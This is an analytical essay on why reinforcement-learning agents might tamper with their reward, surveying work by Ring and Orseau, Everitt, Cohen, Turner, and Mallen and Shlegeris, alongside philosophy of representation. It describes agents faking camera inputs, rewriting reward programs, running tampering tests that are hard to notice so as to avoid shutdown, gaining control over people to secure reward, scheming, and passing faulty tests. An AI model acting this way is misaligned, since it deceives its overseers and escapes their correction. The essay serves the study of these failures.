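Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. It would leave the warehouse camera alone but would have no particular reason to deliver parcels. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's values are too specialised to help with the agents people want to build, and notes that the arguments about the delusion box are not complete proofs.

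The name "delusion box" is misleading for the reinforcement-learning agent, which overwrites only its reward and leaves the rest of its observation intact. Ring and Orseau point out that this agent can still reason and still receives information from the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer observe what is happening in the world.

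This difference becomes important in the second half of the paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau work through a special case in which the only possible replacement is a simpleton agent that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The reinforcement-learning agent can get full reward at every step for as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is survival. Like the robot that hides its photograph, it needs accurate beliefs to protect a false signal, because it has to know what might change its code.

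### Paths from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to show where such incentives can come from. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow from one thing to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. The agent has an instrumental goal of bringing something about if it can do so and this would raise its observed reward. In a diagram, this requires a chain of arrows that starts at a decision, passes through that thing and ends at a reward.

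The warehouse has at least three such chains:

| What the robot changes | Path from action to reward | Is the image accurate? | Does reward depend on a parcel in the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf | Action → shelf → image → reward | Yes | Yes |
| What reaches the camera | Action → link between shelf and image → image → reward | No | Yes |
| The reward program | Action → reward program → reward | Yes | No |

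The designer wants the robot to earn its reward by changing the shelf. The robot tampers with the inputs to the reward function if it uses the photograph, and with the reward function itself if it edits the program. The diagram for input tampering represents the link between the state and the observation as a separate variable that can stay changed from one step to the next, so a photograph left hanging correctly counts as tampering.

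A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. If no path runs from the robot's actions through the reward program to a reward, the robot has no reason to edit the program. If there is such a path, the robot may still gain nothing by editing, for instance because the program already gives full reward in every state. Whether the incentive exists then depends on quantities the diagram omits, such as the 0.8 and the 5% in the examples above. The diagrams also help explain the behaviour of the agents that blocked the camera. Farquhar and colleagues show that an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas an agent that counts only its immediate reward does not.

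Everitt and colleagues use an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid to illustrate both kinds of tampering. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. In one version, two tiles set whether diamonds and rocks count for or against the agent, and stepping on a tile reverses its setting. The agent gets the most observed reward by making both count in its favour and then collecting everything. In the other version, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and visiting a special tile adds a fake diamond to its view. It gets the most observed reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

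An agent can gain by changing its reward function even when it already does its job perfectly. A photograph can never earn the robot more than the highest reward its program gives for some image, so the robot gains from using one only if its actual work earns less than that maximum. A rewritten program can give rewards above it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers an agent that can act once to fix all its later rewards at a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. This is part of an argument that no agent maximising a single reward can be relied on to accept shutdown and correction in every such environment. If the highest ordinary reward is 1 and the new constant is 2.1, the rewrite yields a total discounted reward of at least 18.9 at a discount factor of 0.9, even if the step spent on it earns nothing, compared with 10 for a perfect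 delivery robot. The rewrite also has to succeed only once, while the robot in Africa and Ting's proof must be able to tamper at every step.

Only input tampering makes the observation differ from the fact it indicates. With the photograph in place, the image shows a parcel when the shelf has none. If the robot instead edits the program to give a reward of 1 for every image, the camera still correctly shows an empty shelf. Likewise, the agent that makes rocks count in its favour still sees the rocks as rocks. The reward number is also a signal, and after the edit it no longer indicates a parcel, so it could mislead a supervisor who reads only the reward log. But this is because the edit changed what the number means. The image is still accurate, and the program correctly computes the new reward from it.

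A false image, unlike an edited program, can also mislead the agent that made it. If the robot steers by the same camera, it can no longer see the real shelf, and unless it keeps track of the photograph, it may later take the image as evidence of a parcel. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent's need for information weakens its incentive to tamper when it shares its observations with the reward function. This need does not weaken the incentive when their observations are separate.

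In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a neural network under the second arrangement. A cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it, and a sensor gives a reward for every cell that does not look dirty. The trained robot covered dirt twice, delivered none to the bin and scored 23 out of a possible 24. This was only 3 points more than it would have scored by doing nothing, and the result comes from a single layout. A hand-written policy that did the real cleaning averaged 23.9 across other layouts, so the sensor rewarded cleaning almost as well as covering dirt, though cleaning took more steps. The trained robot's choice did not depend on mistaking covered dirt for a clean floor, because its input marked each covered cell as dirt under a rug.

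## Can an agent learn from reward whether the fact or the signal is its goal?

An agent that maximises observed reward will tamper whenever doing so increases that reward, whatever it believes about the shelf. A designer might try to avoid this by building an agent that starts out unsure of its goal and treats each reward as evidence about what the goal is. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a very capable agent of this kind would probably tamper too, because it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

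### The box and the camera

Their example assumes away the problem of measuring what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera faces the box, and a program reads the digits in the camera's image and gives the agent the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the world, so it has to learn which actions raise the number.

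In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses the agent could form. The "distal" hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box. The "proximal" hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees. There are others, such as that reward equals the number passing along the wire from the digit-reading program, but the first two are enough to show the difficulty.

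As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. If the box shows 0.6, the camera reads 0.6 and the agent gets a reward of 0.6. An agent that starts 99% sure of the box hypothesis will therefore still be 99% sure after ten thousand such rewards.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by blocking the camera's view of the box with a card that shows a different number. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the card shows 1. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the camera hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. The agent gets 1, because the program reads whatever the camera sees. If each hypothesis allows a 1% chance of a fault that produces the other's number, an agent that starts out 99% sure of the box hypothesis will be 50% sure of it after one test and 1% sure after two.

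No such test can show that the reward depends on the box rather than the camera, because the reward would have to follow the box while the camera saw something else, and the wiring rules that out. If the designers object to the card, their objection also has to reach the agent as a signal. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent tries gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, finds that this works, and from then on protects the photograph.

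The interviewer asks why the designers don't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answers that he has seen no convincing way to turn such a sentence into a rule for choosing actions while preserving its meaning, though he doesn't think it is impossible. Language models now act on written instructions, but they learned to do so partly from rewards, and those rewards are ambiguous in the same way.

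### What the card does and does not refute

After the test, the agent correctly believes that the number it receives depends on what the camera shows. How it interprets the result determines whether it has also learned what its goal is.

A third hypothesis is that the goal is to raise the number on the box, and the card made the signal false. It predicts exactly the same rewards as the camera hypothesis, with or without the card, so the test refutes only the version of the box hypothesis in which the signal never fails. But the agent should leave the card up if the camera hypothesis is true, and take it down if the third hypothesis is true.

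An agent that chooses actions by the reward it expects to receive doesn't have to decide whether the fact or the signal is its goal. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 1 with the card in place, so the agent leaves it there. An agent that wanted to achieve whatever the rewards were meant to indicate would have to decide, and it couldn't learn from the rewards which hypothesis is right. Cohen and colleagues accept that the rewards can't settle this, which is why they say no observation can refute the idea that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. But their conclusion that the agent will tamper also requires the agent to treat the reward it receives as proof of success.

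### When the test is worth making

In an online comment, Cohen writes that a far-sighted agent would test the camera hypothesis by tampering "just in case", even if the intended goal seemed quite a bit more plausible.

Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step by honest work and could earn 1 per step with the card if the camera hypothesis is true. To test the hypothesis, it gives up one step's reward, 0.8, to make the card. If it assigns the hypothesis a probability of p and has N steps left afterwards, the expected gain from the test is 0.2 × N × p. The test is therefore worthwhile if p is greater than 4/N.

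| Steps left after the test | Probability of the camera hypothesis that justifies a test |
|---|---|
| 5 | 80% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004% |

An agent with ten thousand steps left should run the test even if it is 99.9% sure of the box hypothesis, but an agent with only five steps left should run it only if it thinks the camera hypothesis is probably true.

This leaves out the risk that someone sees the card and shuts the agent down. A 1% chance of shutdown means an expected loss of 1% of all later reward. The possible gain and loss both grow with the horizon, so the agent should run the test only if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 4%, however many steps it has left. Cohen expects people to switch off an agent that visibly misbehaves, so his argument needs tests that are hard to notice or look innocent.

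### Six assumptions

In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument and estimates how likely each is to fail. The estimates concern extremely advanced agents whose developers make no effort to avoid the assumptions. They are judgments rather than measurements, and Cohen deliberately made them more optimistic than his real views.

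| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Cohen's estimate of the chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of reward, at least as well as people do | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
| It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
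| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| With a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
| It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any winnable game | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

Cohen supports the assumption about forming hypotheses with the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. The agent could hardly outperform a human therapist without forming equally good ideas about what causes the depression and what might relieve it. The main objection is that agents trained on reward may not aim at reward. In reply, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what raises the score and the rest raising it, which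 he regards as deliberately maximising reward.

The reply shows that such an agent must learn where its score comes from, but not that it would rather alter the scoreboard than win the game. A player can use the score to learn the rules and then care about winning within them.

The interviewer also points out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test an agent on imagined new situations and correct it before they occur.

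Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that violates the assumption about rational learning. It considers many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. For any sufficiently novel plan, some model predicts a bad result, so the agent avoids it. Cohen doubts that developers would often build such an agent by accident. Training that keeps an agent close to human behaviour might also violate the assumption, but he expects developers to find such training less useful once agents outperform people.

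The assumption about bias fails for a program that has only ever played chess. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than "reward comes from a memory cell in a computer on Earth that records whether I won at chess". If an agent halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, and the camera hypothesis takes 10 more bits than the box hypothesis, the camera hypothesis has a probability of about one in a thousand. In the example above, a test is then worthwhile only if at least about 4,100 steps remain. If the difference is 30 bits, more than four billion steps must remain.

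Cohen replies that an agent doing useful work in the world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. He also thinks an agent that rejects a reasonable hypothesis without evidence would probably be dogmatic about other things and so less competent. This second reply is weaker, because a designer might be able to make an agent closed-minded only about this question.

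One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent the difference by putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training. Cohen answers that the designers would also need some way to mark those rewards as wrong, such as pressing a button. The camera hypothesis could still fit the data if it became "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", but this would make it somewhat more complicated, while the box hypothesis would be unchanged. Enough such complications might make an agent ignore the camera hypothesis altogether, and Cohen would like people to study whether that could work.

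Short-sighted agents are the clearest exception to the assumption that an agent loses little by running a test, since a test takes up a larger share of the time they care about. Agents that stop learning after training are another exception, because they can't benefit from a test. Cohen replies that many developers will want agents that plan far ahead and keep learning. He adds that anyone who says every test would lose the agent too much is making a claim about every action open to it, and should defend that claim. The risk of being caught seems a better objection than either exception, because it also applies to far-sighted agents that keep learning.

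The remaining assumptions explain why tampering would be catastrophic. Cohen thinks the agent would want to secure its reward for as long as possible, even against remote risks such as a comet hitting the camera, and that it could always use more energy to make the reward safer. The interviewer suggests that the agent could more easily change the number in its own memory. Cohen answers that the reward would then last only until someone switched the agent off, so it would still need to gain control over people. He accepts that sealing the agent in a room with its operator could prevent this if the agent cared only about rewards it received before the door opened, but he doubts that many developers would go to the trouble.

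The interviewer also asks whether several equally capable agents might restrain one another. Cohen thinks they would do better by securing reward for all of them and excluding people. If one agent's goal were to reduce another's reward, he expects the first mistake by either would decide the contest. He agrees that taking over the world is hard, and says his argument doesn't apply to agents that are only about as capable as people. Whether an agent can tell its goal from its signal depends on the assumptions about hypotheses, learning, bias and easy tests, not on these points.

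### When any reward might be false

The camera is accurate until the agent interferes with it. In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a more general case, in which some rewards may be wrong from the start and the agent doesn't know which. Each state s has a true reward R*(s). A corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

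observed reward in s = C(s, R*(s)).

Where the reward is accurate, C leaves it unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it full reward, so C returns 1 there whatever the true reward is.

Another example is a boat race with much the same flaw as Leike and colleagues' grid-world race. An agent that Amodei and Clark trained in 2016 scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The true reward might depend on the boat's final position or its finishing time, and it is zero for circling. The corruption function here represents the gap between the score the game awards and the result the designers wanted, not a sensor fault.

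An agent's regret is the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the environment and acts as well as possible in it. The theorem shows that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy, however it learns from reward, can guarantee regret below half the worst regret that any policy could have.

A two-room house shows where the factor of two comes from. The robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.5 in the kitchen, and can stay in either. The true rewards are 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen in one possible world, and 0 and 1 in another. Each world has a corruption function that produces the observed rewards, so the robot sees the same numbers in both and behaves the same way. If it spends a share f of its time in the shower, it misses an average reward of 1 − f per step in the first world and f in the second. The larger of these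 is always at least 0.5, which is half of what the worst policy misses.

More data doesn't help, because the shower gives the same reading every time and its errors don't average out as random errors would. The boat has the same problem, because its score is consistent with the designers wanting it either to finish the race or to circle in the lagoon.

The theorem makes the extreme assumption that any corruption is possible. Observed reward then has no connection to true reward, so Everitt and colleagues say the result is unsurprising. Their next result is more informative because it assumes a much easier problem. Some states may be known to give correct rewards, and only a limited number of the others can be corrupt. The agent can always move between states and stay where it likes, and many states have a high true reward.

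They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises expected true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. In some sets of environments that meet all these conditions, both agents can miss almost all the available true reward in the long run. Their average regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states, so with ten states it is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

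The agent that treats reward as evidence performs so badly because it can't tell which states are corrupt. It works out which observed value best indicates a high true reward, then looks for a state that shows this value, which may be corrupt. The hypothesis that the card made the signal false has the same problem, because an agent that allows for false signals still needs to know where they occur. The result covers the worst case in specially chosen sets of environments, so it doesn't predict how often ordinary agents would fail. It also assumes that an agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state, but feedback about the state from other states can sometimes expose the error.

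Cohen thinks examples like the boat race can mislead people by suggesting that a designer who thought harder could have written the right reward. The magic box measures the right thing perfectly, but the ambiguity remains. He is right that these are different failures. A better scoring rule would have fixed the boat race, but it would not stop an agent from holding a card in front of a camera.

### What a toad's brain cell is about

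Cohen took the words "distal" and "proximal" from a problem in the philosophy of mind. When a worm crawls past a toad, light from the worm forms a worm-shaped pattern on the toad's retina, which activates a group of cells in the toad's midbrain called T5(2). Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, asks why the cells' activity should mean "there's a worm" and not "there's a worm-shaped pattern on my retina". Philosophers call this the distality problem.

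Statistics alone give the wrong answer about what a representation is about. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, points out that any representation correlates more reliably with the evidence that triggers it than with the thing it is about. People recognise cows by their look, sound and smell, so a horse in a good enough cow costume, with recorded moos and some manure, would fool anyone. By a purely statistical standard, the concept "cow" would be about those cues rather than about cows.

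Artiga and Sebastián add in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that such theories make content depend on how common things are. Some harmless flies look like bees, and predators avoid both. Suppose 40% of these insects are bees, 60% are flies, and both kinds set off the predator's alarm state 60% of the time. Then 60% of the alarms come from flies, although the alarm seems to be about bees. On a purely statistical theory, killing enough bees could change what the predator's state means. Likewise, putting up enough photographs in a warehouse could change what the robot's "parcel" state is about.

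Most replies come from teleosemantics, which explains content by function, meaning what natural selection favoured a mechanism for doing. According to Garson, Karen Neander holds that a state is about worms if some mechanism has the function of producing that state in response to worms. But the same mechanism also has the function of producing it in response to worm-shaped patterns on the retina. Neander chooses between them by noting that the pattern carries information about the worm but not the reverse, so the state is about the worm.

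Peter Schulte objects to Neander's rule by imagining an insect that turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that need potassium and evolve to snap at red insects. Since redness carries information about potassium, the rule implies that the toad's state is about potassium. But Neander thinks that perception represents visible features, such as being small, long and moving lengthwise.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at how the animal uses the state. The toad's state makes it snap its tongue, and snapping helped the toad's ancestors survive only when there was food in front of them. On her account, the state is therefore about food rather than the pattern on the retina. Critics object that this leaves out the features the toad responds to, such as size and movement. The two sides disagree about which property of the prey the toad represents, but they agree that its state is about something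 outside the toad.

Millikan's answer works less well for an agent trained on reward. A worm-shaped pattern without a worm doesn't nourish the toad, but a card that shows 1 reinforces the agent's behaviour as much as a real improvement in the world does. The camera is on the causal path from the agent's action to its reinforcement, whereas the toad's retina isn't on the path from swallowing a worm to being fed. If training is the counterpart of natural selection, a theory based on use could therefore imply that the agent's goal is the signal, although the designers' purpose in installing the camera suggests that it is the fact. A theory of function for machines would need to explain whether the training or the designers' purpose determines the goal.

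### Constancy mechanisms

Schulte's own solution relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception steady while the stimulus changes. A tennis ball looks the same size as it flies towards you, although its image on the retina grows. White paper looks white in bright sun and in a dim room. Many different retinal patterns can produce the same perceptual state, so none of them is a good candidate for what the state is about. In the tennis example, the ball is a better candidate because it is the one cause that all the patterns share.

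Schulte requires the state's content to be the most natural, meaning least disjunctive, of its normal causes. This rules out the answer that the state is about a long list of alternative patterns. Where two causes are equally natural, as with redness and potassium, he chooses the more immediate one.

Garson prefers an older proposal by Fred Dretske. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and both lead to the same internal state. That state is no more about the sight than about the sound, so it is about the snake. Constancy mechanisms are one way to connect many stimuli to one state, and Garson argues that Schulte gives no reason to require them. Schulte could reply that he is explaining only perception within a single sense, but Garson thinks a more general theory is better if it works.

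Dretske also deals with the list of patterns differently, by pointing out that some animals can learn new signs of a snake, such as its smell. The list is then open-ended, and only the snake stays the same as the animal learns new signs. Garson finds Schulte's requirement of naturalness ad hoc, whereas Dretske relies only on an ability that some animals have. This seems right for animals that learn, but it leaves the problem unsolved for those that don't. Dretske accepted a similar limit, since he thought that a bacterium with a single magnetic sensor has no clear capacity to misrepresent anything.

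### Meaning and future behaviour

Suppose Cohen's agent reads the box's number from different distances, in different light, and from a loudspeaker that announces it. On either Dretske's or Schulte's theory, its internal state "the number is 0.4" is about the number on the box. But the agent might still hold up the card. To plan the test, it needs one state about the box and another about the camera, because it has to predict what will happen when the number on the box differs from the camera's reading. The theories of content explain how it can have both states, and Cohen asks which will guide its actions.

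The theories have some bearing on that choice. With several sensors, the camera hypothesis becomes a list in which reward follows the camera, the loudspeaker, or some combination of them. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses might then prefer the box for much the same reason that Schulte does. Schulte's preference is a rule for philosophers who assign meanings, whereas the agent's would be a feature of its learning algorithm, and a designer could try to strengthen that preference. However, the readings are eventually combined in one memory cell, and "reward is the number in this cell" is again a short hypothesis. No philosopher proposes that the toad's cells are about their own activity, but an agent can have the contents of its own memory as a goal.

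A difference in meaning also need not produce a difference in behaviour. On theories that base meaning on selection, two machines with identical circuits could have states with different meanings because their histories differ, but they would still respond to a card in exactly the same way.

Philosophers who have applied these theories to AI mostly ask whether a machine's states are about the world at all. In "The Vector Grounding Problem" (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that some language models' states are about the world because of their causal and historical connections to it, particularly after training on human feedback. In "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines" (2021), Patrick Butlin thinks this depends on a system's tasks, so a model that performs only linguistic tasks can't represent concrete objects, but a chatbot with tasks in the wider world might. If a warehouse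 robot meets these conditions, its "parcel" state is about parcels, and the robot can know that the shelf is empty when it hangs up the photograph.

Such questions are hard to settle by experiment. Buckner's main example is whether chimpanzees understand what others see. Robert Lurz proposed a test with two chimpanzees competing for bananas. The first, which is dominant, takes yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. The second learns separately that a transparent red screen makes yellow things look orange. If the second then goes for a yellow banana behind a red screen, Lurz would conclude that it knows the banana looks orange to its rival. Buckner replies that the second chimpanzee might have learned only that yellow objects behind red screens have the same effect on behaviour as orange objects in plain view.

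Each improved experiment can be given a new explanation of this kind by adding more cues, just as the camera hypothesis can accommodate the button by adding one more condition. Buckner concludes that researchers must either agree on what counts as representing a mental state or stop describing their dispute in terms of representation. The designer of a warehouse robot doesn't need that agreement, because choosing between explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation makes no practical difference. But a robot that checks both its camera and its gripper might be aiming at a parcel, or at the right image together with the right pressure. Either goal would produce the same behaviour until the robot found a way to fake both the image and the pressure.

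## Does reinforcement learning produce agents that seek reward?

Africa and Ting's proof and Cohen's argument both concern agents that choose actions by the reward they expect. Developers rarely write such a rule into an agent. Instead, they reward a neural network for some of what it does, and this training produces its rule for choosing actions. The training algorithm pushes the network towards actions that earned more reward, but the network might end up aiming at reward, at a parcel on the shelf, or at neither.

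### Reward as a weight on past actions

Policy gradient methods are a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the policy acts for a while, with some randomness in its choices, and a program records what it observed, what it did and which rewards followed. For the action at each step t, the program computes the return, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later ones discounted:

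Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

It then changes the network's internal numbers:

new numbers = old numbers + step size × Gₜ × gradient.

The gradient is the direction of change that most increases the logarithm of the probability of the action the policy took.

Suppose the warehouse robot either delivers a parcel or waits, and a single number z sets the probability of a delivery at 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At first z is 0, so the probability is 50%. The robot happens to deliver, and the return is 1. For this policy the gradient is 1 minus the current probability of a delivery, or 0.5. With a step size of 1, the update raises z to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A return of 2 would have raised the probability to 73%, and a return of 0 would have changed nothing. Many algorithms first subtract an estimate of the usual return, so that actions with worse results than usual become less likely.

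The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The program that updates the network receives the reward but usually doesn't give it to the network as an input. A policy could therefore make a million deliveries without containing any representation of reward.

The update also does not depend on why the policy acted. It reinforces a knock that puts the photograph in place, whether the knock was accidental or deliberate.

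A policy gradient can strengthen only what the policy has tried. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of hanging the photograph at each step, its chance of doing so even once in 10,000 steps is only about 1%. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this to motives, since the reward function evaluates only the ones that exploration brings out. A model's starting point matters for a similar reason. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A motive that rarely affects a model's actions has few chances to be reinforced, even if it would earn more reward.

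### Turner's argument and the reply from planning

In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained policy doesn't generally aim at reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, so the policy's aims depend on what those computations were. If a robot delivered a parcel because it detected a gap on the shelf, the update strengthens the link between gaps and deliveries. For the robot to seek reward, training would have to strengthen a computation that predicts reward and uses the prediction to choose actions, and the policy may not contain one.

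This shows that training an agent on reward doesn't by itself imply that the agent will want reward, though it still might. Turner later wrote that he should have said at the start that he was discussing model-free policy gradient algorithms, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. Model-free algorithms don't use a model of what actions lead to.

Model-based agents are different because many of them learn to predict both the next state and the next reward, then search for the plan with the highest predicted total reward. Reward is therefore a quantity in their decision procedure. Such a robot could compare a predicted reward of 0.8 for doing the task with 1 for hanging the photograph, and choose the photograph without ever having tried it. It would do this only if it had learned that reward depends on the camera image rather than on the shelf itself, which is the distinction at issue in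 Cohen's argument.

Developers often train language models with model-free algorithms, but the trained models can reason about several options and predict how a grader will react to each. A policy gradient update can strengthen that reasoning like any other computation. "Model-free" describes only the training algorithm, so Turner's argument applies less strongly to a language model than to a small network that plays video games.

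An agent that plans does not necessarily seek reward. It does so only if its planning process ranks outcomes by reward, and training might instead teach it to rank them by something that reliably came with reward. People plan, and reward signals in the brain shape what they learn, yet many say they would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that supplies a lifetime of pleasant experiences, because they would rather be with their actual friends.

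### The agent that ran right

An early experiment produced an agent that seemed to pursue neither the reward signal nor the fact it indicated. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles.

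This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that its designers didn't intend. Unlike the boat race, the game had a correct reward rule. The reward was the signal, and the fact it indicated was that the character had reached the coin. An agent that ran to the end of the level instead neither reached the coin nor received the reward.

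The experiment can't completely separate the agent's goal from its beliefs. An agent that wanted reward, and wrongly believed that the right-hand wall supplied it, would have behaved the same way. The agent was no longer learning during the test, so a missing reward couldn't have corrected that belief. But this explanation requires a small network to represent a reward that it never received as an input, so a learned tendency to run right is a simpler explanation.

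Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in a game where the agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. A reward-seeking agent with an accurate understanding of the game would have had no reason to do so.

Both agents were small networks trained on one kind of game. They show that reward can instil a goal that happens to accompany success, but not how often this happens in a model that has read about coins, graders and reinforcement learning. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go and get it, because running right no longer always earned the reward.

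### Which motives does training favour?

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris generalise this in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). A motive gains influence over a network's behaviour to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. Influence here means how far the AI's actions depend on the motive. The example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, which is a network that rates the agent's output. A simplified version of the causal graph is:

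actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → long-term consequences

We can predict how well a motive will do by finding its target in the graph and checking whether an agent pursuing that target would also increase the motive's influence. The target doesn't have to be reward. An agent that wants to pass tests earns reward in the process. An agent that wants some long-term result, such as a world with more paperclips, needs influence after training to achieve it, so it also has a reason to earn reward.

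Whether a goal directed at a side effect of success survives training depends on what the agent is able to do. Suppose a program copies each reward into a log file, and an agent wants the number in the file to be high. While the agent can raise that number only by passing tests, training favours this goal. If the agent learns to edit the file, it can raise the number without raising the reward used for training, and the goal loses its advantage.

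Mallen and Shlegeris identify several kinds of motive that can lead an agent to get maximum reward. Fitness-seekers want influence itself or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Schemers want a consequence of having influence, such as long-term power, and seek reward as a means to it. An agent with a mixture of narrower motives can also get maximum reward if each motive applies in the right situations. For instance, Anthropic researchers found that a model they had trained cared about reward hacking in coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

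An agent that pursues the developer's intended goal also earns the maximum reward if the reward is accurate. Suppose 5 of 100 coding tasks have faulty tests, which only wrong code can pass. An agent that always writes the code the developer wants passes 95 tasks, while one that writes whatever passes the tests passes all 100. An agent that writes what the developer wants unless a test looks faulty, and then satisfies the test, also passes all 100. Developers can narrow the gap between these scores by repairing the tests. They can also use inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training to permit whatever passes the tests, so that satisfying a faulty test no longer counts as disobedience.

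Training doesn't always produce the motive with the highest score. A model may never try the wrong code that would pass the five faulty tests, and then training can't reinforce it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the other influences on a model's motives to the prior probabilities in Bayes' rule. As an invented example, suppose the odds before training are 20 to 1 that a model will follow the developer's intention rather than seek reward. If training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 8, the odds still favor the intended motive by 2.5 to 1.

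These prior influences favour different motives. Text written by people, and documents that describe how the model should behave, may make the intended goal easy for a network to learn. A bias towards simplicity may favour a single goal such as reward, which applies in every task. There are far more possible long-term goals than varieties of reward-seeking, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time why earning reward serves its long-term goal. If that reasoning never changes what it does in training, the reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving an agent that simply wants reward. If thinking takes time, narrow habits may be favoured over all of these motives. These influences are not quantified, so the graph can show which motives are viable but not how likely each one is.

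### More than one signal to seek

Reward is only one point in a chain of causes. Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously the possibility that agents seek nearby points in that chain. These goals are similarly simple and work across many tasks, but they can lead to different behaviour.

One agent might want a high total reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another might care only about the return on its current action, which is the quantity that multiplies the update. The two behave identically if there is no discounting and the only reward comes at the end, as is standard for language models. They can differ when rewards arrive at several steps. For example, if the choice is between a reward of 1 now and 1.05 at the next step, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces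 the later reward to 0.945. The agent that cares about the return would then take the 1, while the agent that wants the highest undiscounted total would wait for the 1.05.

An influence-seeker seeks to keep affecting what the AI does after training, and will give up reward to do so. Developers could try to distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the AI full control over its own training inside an isolated container. The table applies this test to the coding agents above.

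| What the agent wants | Tasks passed out of 100, with 5 faulty tests | Likely response to the honest test |
|---|---|---|
| The code the developer wants | 95 | Leaves the reward alone |
| High reward on the episode | 100 | Sets its reward to the maximum, if it believes the offer |
| Influence after training | 100 | Leaves the reward alone, to avoid retraining |
| A long-term result that requires influence | 100 | Leaves the reward alone, for the same reason |
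| A mixture of narrower things | 100 | Depends on which of its motives the test sets off |

An agent that takes the offered reward reveals something about its motives, but one that declines could be any of several kinds, including a reward-seeker that suspects the developers will interrupt it. If developers train models until they pass the test, they may end up with reward-seekers that no longer believe the offer, or with influence-seekers. Mallen suggests keeping some good checks out of training so that models can't learn to pass them. Competition makes this harder, because a developer that keeps finding bad motives must either release the model anyway, train away the warning signs, or fall behind.

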